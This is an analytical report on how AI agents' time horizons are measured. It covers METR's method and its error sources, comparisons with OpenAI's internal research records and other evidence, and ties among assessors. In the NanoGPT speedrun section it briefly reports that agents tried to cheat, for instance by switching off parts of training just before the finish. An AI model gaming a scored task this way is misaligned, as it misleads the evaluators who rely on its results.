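In the table, "shared" means at least one other listed conclusion depends on the same input, and "separate" means none does. "Mixed" means a combination of the two, and a dash means the conclusion doesn't directly depend on that input. The entries for the AI Futures Project are based on Witkin's and Naam's accounts of what its forecasts rely on.

| Conclusion (2026) | Task source | Human times | Scaffold | Statistical fit | Who ran the tests | Model access |
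|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January: horizons double every 89 days | Shared: METR's suite | Shared: METR's | Shared: METR's | Shared: METR's curve | Shared: METR | Shared: developers |
| AI Futures Project, April: every 4 to 4.5 months | Shared: METR's suite | Shared: METR's | Shared: METR's | Mixed: METR's curve, own forecasting model | Shared: METR | Shared: developers, via METR |
| AISI, May: METR's 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months | Shared: METR's suite | Shared: METR's | Shared: METR's | Mixed: METR's curve, AISI's trend | Shared: METR | Shared: developers, via METR |
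| AISI, February: cyber horizons double every 4.7 months | Separate: AISI's cyber suite | Separate: AISI's experts | Separate: AISI's simple scaffold | Mixed: same measure, AISI's calculation | Separate: AISI | Shared: developers |
| METR, June: GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research | Mixed: METR's suite, OpenAI's benchmark scores | Shared: METR's | Mixed: METR's, OpenAI's | Shared: METR's curve (result not robust) | Mixed: METR, OpenAI | Shared: OpenAI |
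| METR, November: Anthropic's research is moving about twice as fast | Mixed: Anthropic's index; much else undisclosed | – | – | Separate: growth of Anthropic's index | Mixed: Anthropic's scores, METR's interviews | Shared: Anthropic |
| OpenAI, November: agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks | Separate: OpenAI's own research | Separate: OpenAI's estimates | Separate: OpenAI's coding agents | Separate: success rate by task length | Separate: OpenAI | Separate: its own models |

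A few shared suites do explain the agreement on the doubling time of general software tasks. The first three rows are three interpretations of one set of test results. If METR's human completion times or choice of tasks distorts the trend, all three estimates are distorted in the same way, so the effective number of assessors for those inputs is one. Anthropic's "roughly every four months" would raise that number only if Anthropic had fitted the figure to its own test results. AISI's cyber estimate does raise it, but by less than one, because it uses the same kind of measure on many of the same models.

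The claim that assessors share inputs is overstated for research automation. OpenAI's November figure shares none of METR's inputs, and the verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol from METR (2026) ultimately didn't rely on a time horizon. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes how METR's estimate for Anthropic used scores on the company's capability index as well as staff polls and interviews. These verdicts do share a reliance on the developer. OpenAI supplied benchmark scores for METR's June verdict, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November conclusions. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of that evidence Anthropic had already used to reach its own view.

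## What errors could the time-horizon method pass on to everyone who uses it?

Anyone who reuses METR's time horizons also takes on any errors in them. For a single recent model, those errors could easily make the published figure double or half what it should be. The doubling time is less affected, because many errors distort the horizons of old and new models by the same factor. Errors that grow with task length could change it, however, and METR has the least evidence about its longest tasks, which the newest models' horizons depend on.

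### From timed tasks to a doubling time

Alexander Barry of METR describes the procedure in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). METR first times skilled people as they attempt the tasks. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people finished in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. If nobody completed or attempted a task, a researcher estimates the time, sometimes after consulting an expert.

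Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that no family dominates. It then fits the logistic curve from the previous section, whose formula can also take the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

with t for the human time, h for the 50% horizon and β for the steepness, as before. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h · (1/4)^(1/β).

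Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 4 at 16 hours, and the only curve through both points has h = 4 hours and β = 1. The model's 80% horizon is therefore one hour, and its 50% horizon is four hours, even if the suite contains no four-hour tasks. If the best model eight months earlier had a 50% horizon of one hour, horizons have doubled twice in eight months, or once every four months. In practice, METR fits a trend line to many models instead of comparing two.

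METR estimates sampling error by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, it put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa of METR, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The interval doesn't account for errors in how long the tasks take humans, because the calculation treats those times as exact.

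### Which errors cancel out

If all the human times were wrong by the same factor, the whole trend line would move but the doubling time would not change. If only the times for long tasks were too high, the method would overstate the time horizons of newer models more than those of older ones, and the line would be too steep. The size of the error in the slope depends on how many doublings the line covers. In the invented cases below, the human times are right for the shortest tasks that a trend depends on and wrong for the longest.

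| Human times for the longest tasks | True doubling time, if METR measured 4 doublings in 16 months | True doubling time, if METR measured 13 doublings in 91 months |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.0 months | 7.0 months |
| Twice too long | 5.3 months | 7.6 months |
| Four times too long | 8.0 months | 8.3 months |
| Half as long as they should be | 3.2 months | 6.5 months |

The task lengths in METR's suite span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. Kwa argues that even errors correlated with task length would therefore have little effect on the doubling time. This argument is a good defence of the trend since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found the same 196-day doubling time for that period after the January revision, although it kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

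The argument is much weaker for the four-month figure on which the assessors agree, because that figure covers only the most recent doublings. Kwa himself relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

### Tasks that a program can score

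A program has to be able to score every task in the suite, which rules out much of what engineers do. In January 2026, Witkin quoted METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. METR's tasks leave little room for value judgements, involve no other agents, rarely limit resources, seldom penalize a single mistake and take place in an environment that changes only when the model acts on it. METR's researchers also rated every task of a minute or longer on 16 signs of "messiness", or ways real work tends to be harder. No model passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin sees a strong case for treating that as METR's main result.

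Kwa and colleagues found similar trends, with more noise, in various subsets of their tasks. But Kwa accepts that the horizons themselves depend heavily on the kind of work. In a follow-up study, METR's method gave fairly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. He also couldn't explain a result from SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. The price of a job should reflect the hours it takes, but price didn't correlate with how often models succeeded.

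Some readers took the follow-up study as support for METR's trend. In a reply on Transformer, Witkin objected that the study's other benchmarks had many of the same faults. Annotators had guessed many of the human times, the tasks were unrealistic in similar ways, and developers were training their models aggressively for all of the benchmarks. He concluded that the results had too many correlated sources of error for their agreement to count as confirmation. He didn't estimate how large the shared errors were, so his objection weakens the support for the trend but doesn't show that the trend is wrong.

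A fixed gap in AI performance between tidy and messy work would not change the doubling time, but the gap may be widening. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in both fields, and developers have explicitly targeted them. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. A four-month doubling time could be correct for METR's kind of task but too short for research work in general, as Naam argues from company records.

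### About three people per task

The human times come from a small group. METR recruited 140 people to time HCAST tasks, primarily through its employees' professional network. Witkin calculates that the original suite relied on 286 successful attempts at 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. He considers this sample far too small and too biased to represent software engineers. He also objects that METR paid the testers by the hour, at $50 to $100, so they earned more by working slowly.

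But the pay scheme also rewarded speed. By Witkin's account, the fastest tester on a task earned a bonus equal to the hourly rate multiplied by the testers' average time on it. On a task averaging two hours, a tester paid $100 an hour could gain $100 by deliberately taking an extra hour, but lose a $200 bonus by no longer being the fastest. Which incentive was stronger would depend on whether testers thought they could win the bonus.

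Kwa replies that consistency mattered most. METR's testers were skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and he accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. He estimates that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. For instance, taking the arithmetic mean of several people's times would raise the averages by about 25%.

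*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such problems affect the results. The pseudonymous author, who says AI wrote practically all of the code, treated the human times as uncertain and repeated METR's analysis in several ways. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were less stable. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as testers typically differ from one another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of four months, that error equals nearly five months of progress.

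Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves these attempts out because, according to Kwa, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Leaving them out makes AI systems look less capable, so not all criticisms of METR's human times imply that it exaggerates AI capability.

The way METR assigned tasks to testers might have biased its estimate of the doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, those tasks would look shorter than they would be for a typical tester. The newest models' horizons would then be too short relative to those of older models, and true progress would be faster than METR measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

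*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* also argues that METR probably understates the pace of progress, because it holds models to the same success rate at every task length instead of comparing them with people. The post concedes that individual horizons are quite sensitive to the human baseline, but a stronger baseline moved its estimated date for human-level performance only from early to late 2026.

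### Estimated times for the longest tasks

At METR's hourly rates, timing one person on a 30-hour attempt would cost $1,500 to $3,000 before bonuses, and the person might still fail. METR therefore relies on estimates of how long most of its longer tasks take people. Barry checked the estimates against timed attempts on tasks that had both. His analysis suggests that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of about three for individual timed attempts.

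Even if estimates of task length are right on average, the highest ones are probably too high. The suite has few very long tasks, so a task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be an overestimated 10-hour task than an underestimated 40-hour one.

Barry tried two corrections. Counting every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. He then added random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. For the best models in general, Barry suggests a reduction of about 30%, but he can't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

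This error could distort the trend, because in Barry's analysis it made no substantial difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons of three hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released six months later, which implies a doubling every three months. Barry's lower figure for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every four and a half months. A trend line fitted to many models would change less than this two-model comparison, but in the same direction.

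### Training on similar tasks

A model could also score well because it has already seen the answers. Witkin reports that about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original suite. Of those 35, 11 consisted of tasks with public solutions and another ten of tasks that were public without their solutions. He argues that if models had memorised some of the answers, their scores would rise unevenly and nobody could tell how much of the growth was real.

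Barry counted 34 public tasks among the 228 in the revised suite, or 15%, and recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that difference came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On one of them, training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at optimisation problems, so Barry suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect one model's horizon.

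Removing public tasks can reveal leaked answers, but it can't show whether developers have trained their models on similar problems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and an automatic check rewards its successes. Kwa points out that any task a program can grade can be used for this training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies use in training, which he calls hard. Models gain real skill from this training, but it may not extend to work that can't be scored automatically.

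If developers had always trained on such tasks to the same extent, the effect on the trend would largely cancel out. But reinforcement learning has grown, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that horizon growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. On that view, the recent doubling time accurately measures a temporary period of faster growth.

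### Too few hard tasks

A suite can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model fails. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. No task in the suite was longer than 30 hours. According to Lee, METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein stressed that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. The true horizon could also be longer than the estimate. The METR staff member noted that agents had written a browser and a C compiler, well-specified jobs that would take people weeks or months, and had done better than their measured horizons suggested.

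With so few failures on long tasks, the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower. This pushes the 50% point towards longer tasks. Barry showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

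A mistake in METR's calculation had a similar effect until 3 March 2026. The software penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones, so it exaggerated growth. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of four months. Over two years of rapid doublings, that would change the doubling time by only a few per cent, so the mistake probably explains little of the gap between METR's January estimate of 89 days and AISI's 4.2 months. Anyone who copied METR's horizons before the correction also copied the mistake, and comparing those copies with one another could not have exposed it.

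Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A version that gave every model's curve the same steepness best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Most alternatives produced estimates within METR's confidence intervals, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

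Extrapolation adds a further problem. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of progress to METR's results. All four fitted the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. Kwa gives an example from the AI Futures Project's forecast, where changing the setting for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data from which to choose that setting.

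### Unequal steps in difficulty

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption. It re-analyses the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to describe how difficulty for AI rises with human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks that take a person half an hour were hardly more difficult for these models than tasks that take two minutes.

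A model could therefore move from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement, but needed a much larger improvement to move from 30 minutes to five hours, also a tenfold increase. The same distance on METR's chart represents different amounts of progress at different times.

On task families left out of the fit, Nguyen and Fithian's approach predicted results better than a version of METR's method on all 12 of their scores. The change mattered most for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their estimates moved outside METR's confidence intervals. The two methods nearly agreed for the strongest models, so this flaw affects the history of the trend more than the latest figures. They also found that repeated attempts carry less information than their number suggests. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of attempts by one model at the same task are all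 passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on the suite without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability at these tasks even where hours of human work are a misleading unit for it.

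Both outside re-analyses use METR's data, so they test how METR turns passes and failures into horizons and a trend, but not whether it chose the right tasks. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks are representative of real ones, while ErnestScribbler varied only the human times. If the suite favours the kind of work AI is improving at fastest, both re-analyses would reproduce that bias.

### METR's second suite

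METR's second suite, TH2, addresses the shortage of hard tasks. Kinniment and colleagues used it for the time horizons in their November update, drawing on both timed human attempts and estimates of difficulty. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than those in the original suite, so the human times for the longest tasks still depend at least partly on estimates.

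TH2's reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. This is between the 2.9 months for models since 2024 and the 4.3 months for models since 2023 in METR's January revision. The new result makes it less likely that the fast trend was a by-product of a suite that had become too easy.

Estimated task times still pose a risk. At TH2's pace, four doublings take 14.4 months. If the estimates for the longest tasks in that stretch of the trend were too high by a factor of two relative to those for the shortest, horizons would really have doubled only three times, or once every 4.8 months. Longer tasks also raise Nguyen and Fithian's problem again, because there is no prior reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily with human time beyond the old 30-hour limit. If week-long tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, a small improvement in a model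 would look like a sudden leap.

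## Do measurements made in other ways give the same answer?

Measurements that don't use METR's tasks or human completion times also show AI agents improving fast, and one company's records suggest a similar pace. But they differ from METR's results on how capable the agents are. On real research work, agents start to fail at much shorter tasks than their benchmark horizons suggest. When people have judged AI systems on open-ended research, the systems have fallen short, though the samples were small.

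### Success rates on OpenAI's own research

OpenAI explained in September how it calculated success rates for its own research tasks. An AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded. The company left out uncertain outcomes and any chart point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The November figures come from an updated version of the method.

These records don't use METR's tasks or human times, but they also measure difficulty in human hours and are also weighted somewhat toward work with a clear result. The classifier could only judge tasks whose outcome it could establish, so work that is hard to check is probably missing from OpenAI's figures too.

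From March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the kinds of task stayed the same, the length at which agents succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, a conclusion that doesn't depend on METR's curve.

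A rough estimate of the horizons does need the curve. The figures below come from fitting it to OpenAI's two time bands, each placed at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% result is close to the four-month doubling time the assessors agree on. The 80% result appears to conflict seriously with it, but small changes in the data would alter that result a lot, because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 36% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 13 minutes and would not have grown. At 34%, it would be 20 minutes. The same changes would move the 50% horizon by about three minutes.

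A bigger problem for both rows is that researchers choose what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what they delegate. The effect could be large. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring training runs (79% success) and writing code for the systems that run finished models (25%). If monitoring grew from a fifth of the tasks to three fifths, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. That is about the same rise as OpenAI measured on two- to four-hour tasks.

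The choice of tasks could also hide progress. In September, OpenAI observed that researchers were increasingly giving agents higher-level and longer tasks. If the work within each time band also became harder, agents improved faster than the success rates show. OpenAI's figures support a fast trend, but we can't tell from them whether the doubling time is four months or six or seven.

Success also varies widely between kinds of work, so no single time horizon describes them all well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives August-to-October success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains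 and evaluates models.

### Naam's gap between benchmarks and company records

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the author and investor Ramez Naam compares charts based on METR's horizons with OpenAI's records and with a similar chart from Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for Google's tasks and an "adjusted 16 minutes" for OpenAI's.

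For the benchmark estimate, Naam converted ECI scores into METR-style horizons, treating about five index points as one doubling of the horizon. The converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which works out to nearly nine hours for OpenAI's models and about six for Google's. Naam concludes that the charts may be right about a benchmark but are wrong about the use of AI to improve AI.

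The conversion explains only part of the gap. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Using that measured figure instead of the converted ones still leaves a 15-fold gap for OpenAI and a 27-fold gap for Google, although this compares an older model's benchmark result with newer agents' work.

The conversion may also have predicted benchmark results fairly well. Naam cites a chart by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's newer suite, TH2, later gave a similar result. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, The Information, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If so, the main disagreement is between results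 on benchmark tasks and results on company work, whichever way one estimates the benchmark horizon.

Part of that disagreement may come from whose time is used to measure the tasks. Naam says a specialist in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed. A job that takes an OpenAI specialist 16 minutes could then take one of METR's testers more than two and a half hours, and Naam's gaps would shrink to about three and four times. This correction is needed only if OpenAI's estimates are for specialists. Its September post refers simply to the time "a human" would take, which could mean an ordinary skilled programmer.

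Impossible tasks also lower the company figures. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and sometimes the agents' tools break. If 15% of tasks fail for these reasons, agents must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On the example curve from the previous section, which has a 50% horizon of four hours, they would do so only on tasks of up to 15 minutes. If every task were solvable, they would reach 80% on tasks of up to an hour. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, agents could never exceed 80%.

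Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this problem, and says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. He mentions no adjustment to Google's nine-minute figure, so the 41-fold gap is the less reliable of his two figures. An 80% horizon is a poor choice for comparing a benchmark with office work, because only the benchmark has had its broken tasks removed.

The comparison is more reliable at 50% success, where the same 15% of spoiled tasks would shorten the horizon by less than a third. OpenAI's two time bands imply a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes in October. If the "working week" on METR's new suite is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is about 18 times as long. Allowing for specialists who work up to ten times faster reduces the gap to between 2 and 18 times. So a gap probably remains, but it could be much smaller than 33 or 41 times.

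A gap of this size would not be surprising. In METR's 2025 comparison of different kinds of work, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR (2026) also points out that its tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person. That makes it unclear whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project. Agents' performance also dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

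The gap may differ between real projects. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff considered it implausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December 2026. The working-week result on TH2 fits that prediction. Yet in October, OpenAI's agents failed more than half of their two- to four-hour research tasks. Both results can be right if agents handle a precise specification, such as that of a C compiler, much better than an ordinary request from a colleague.

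Naam's claim about growth is harder to assess than his claim about the level. He argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts predicted. Faisal reports that the gap with AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, roughly tripled after June. Even if OpenAI's horizon had not grown at all, its gap with a forecast of doubling every four months would have widened by at most about 2.4 times in five months. The tripling is therefore stronger evidence against AI 2027, which predicted faster growth, than against the four-month trend. The two-band estimate above also shows how easily a small change in success rates can alter an 80% horizon.

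### Comparing costs on the NanoGPT speedrun

Outsiders can't inspect most of OpenAI's or Google's tasks, but they can see what people achieved in the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that METR used for its expenditure horizon. Since May 2024, 82 improvements have cut the time to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two.

The expenditure horizon is the budget above which people become better value than an AI agent. It includes computing costs and gives credit for partial progress, whereas a time horizon counts only passes and failures.

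The Decoder reports that METR let agents work alone on a highly optimised version from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speed-up of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that people need $2,500 for each 1%, so they would have achieved about 4% with $10,000. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

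These results agree with the time-horizon work on the direction of progress, because the newer models made real gains and the older ones didn't. They also suggest a similar level for the best models. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for human labour, the highest expenditure horizon, $3,300, would pay for 22 hours of work. METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. This comparison is rough because the two measures are different, but it shows that agents can be competitive with people for about three working days on a problem where solutions can be scored by timing them.

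The agents' contribution is small compared with the whole contest, on which METR estimates people have spent $250,000 worth of effort. The cost of the human effort is also very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed. If METR underestimated that time, human progress costs more than $2,500 for each 1%, and the agents look better by comparison.

The study doesn't use the human times from METR's task suite, but METR ran it, and the models came from the same developers. Opus 4.6 also did unusually well in METR's suite at the kind of optimisation a speedrun rewards. The study is therefore a better check on METR's human times than on METR's choice of tasks.

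### People working with AI

Most researchers use agents as assistants, so the success of an agent working alone can be a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. In 2025, METR tested the effect on people directly in a randomised trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks (METR's *November 2025 progress report*). In the trial, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down by 19%, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*.

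That result showed that longer time horizons alone aren't enough to infer faster research. It didn't prove the time-horizon trend wrong, because a model can complete more benchmark tasks each month and still slow down an expert on a familiar project. The result also concerned models that are now far out of date.

METR then began a larger trial, which had about 40 developers and 300 completed tasks by November 2025. The spread of AI made the results hard to interpret. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that developers' expectations about where AI would help affected which tasks they submitted. If they held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use AI, the trial would have underestimated AI's benefit. Many developers also ran agents on several tasks at once, so the time taken on each task no longer measured their overall speed.

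METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the selection problem by giving everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

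The pilot supports the claim that newer models help people more, and it measures working time directly instead of estimating it. It doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Its task, like most in METR's suite, has a result that a computer can measure. METR published the pilot as a note, and its notes get less review than its full research posts.

The pilot's figure of 1.8 does not confirm METR's estimate, reported by The Indian Express, that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. The pilot compared two models on one eight-hour task, while the estimate compares the growth of a capability index in two periods. The figures could be close by chance, and METR produced both.

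OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. It reports that the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. According to Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers in another internal poll preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024.

These answers suggest that agents are valuable even though they fail often. An agent that succeeds less than half the time can still save hours if a researcher can quickly tell when it has failed. But the questions were hypothetical, and the respondents work for a company that sells the product. The answers also don't measure how fast research progresses, because computing power and human decisions can delay a project even when the coding goes faster.

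### Research that a program can't score

METR's November update included two tests that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's account. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results.

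Models are improving even on these tasks. Faisal reports that METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" in evaluation design, whereas every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". That rating is hard to fully reconcile with a verdict that no design was useful, unless METR's standard for usefulness was stricter than the bar. METR has too few judgement tasks to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

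Reports from inside OpenAI describe similar weaknesses in everyday research. According to TechRadar, agents still struggle with research judgement and experiment planning, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers think agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close review before anyone scales it up. These accounts suggest that an agent can seem to finish a research task without producing acceptable work, but they don't show how often that happens.

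OpenAI's staff also credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, although models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, however, Infobae reports that researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. In September, OpenAI found that high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

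None of this evidence depends on METR's human completion times or its curve, and OpenAI's accounts come from a different organisation and a different kind of record. METR's tests and OpenAI's accounts both suggest that AI systems can't yet do open-ended research without people. Their agreement is stronger evidence than several interpretations of one chart would be.

This evidence may have its own shared bias. METR's researchers judged whether AI could design evaluations, which is their own job. OpenAI's researchers were deciding how much credit they deserved for their own models. People in that position may underrate work that differs from what they would have done. Nothing suggests that this bias produced the results, but blind comparisons with human work would help rule it out.

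### Which claims survive

| Claim | Results from other methods | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction:** AI agents are getting better at long tasks | Success at OpenAI rose in both time bands. Newer models did better on the NanoGPT speedrun, in METR's pilot with researchers and in evaluation design. | Yes, on every measure with results for both older and newer models |
| **Rate:** horizons double about every four months | AISI's cyber tasks gave 4.7 months in February. OpenAI's records suggest about five months at 50% success, if researchers kept delegating similar work. Growth at 80% success is too uncertain to use. | Partly, for work with a clear result |
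| **Level:** the best models complete tasks that take people many hours or days | Agents at OpenAI failed more than half of two- to four-hour tasks. Naam's 80% horizons are 9 and 16 minutes. The best agents on the NanoGPT speedrun were competitive with people for the equivalent of up to 22 hours. | For some well-specified tasks, but not for company research in general |
| **Readiness:** AI systems can't yet do open-ended research without people | METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. Work that OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can need substantial human correction. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most central ideas. | Yes, though from small samples and judges with a stake in the answer |

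## How closely are the assessors connected through staff, funding and access?

The main assessors have close ties with one another. Senior people at METR and at the British and American institutes used to work for developers whose models they now assess. The British institute helps to fund METR, and METR can test unreleased models only with the developers' permission. These ties could lead several assessors to make the same mistake, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

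### Careers and offices

METR began inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another non-profit. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the group in 2022, according to Business Standard. METR's *Updates* show that the group, then called ARC Evals, announced its departure from ARC on 19 September 2023 and became METR on 4 December. Barnes is now its chief executive.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded ARC, METR's parent organisation. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US institute, a government assessor. Mother Jones reports that he was on OpenAI's board by November 2026 and that he is married to Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff.

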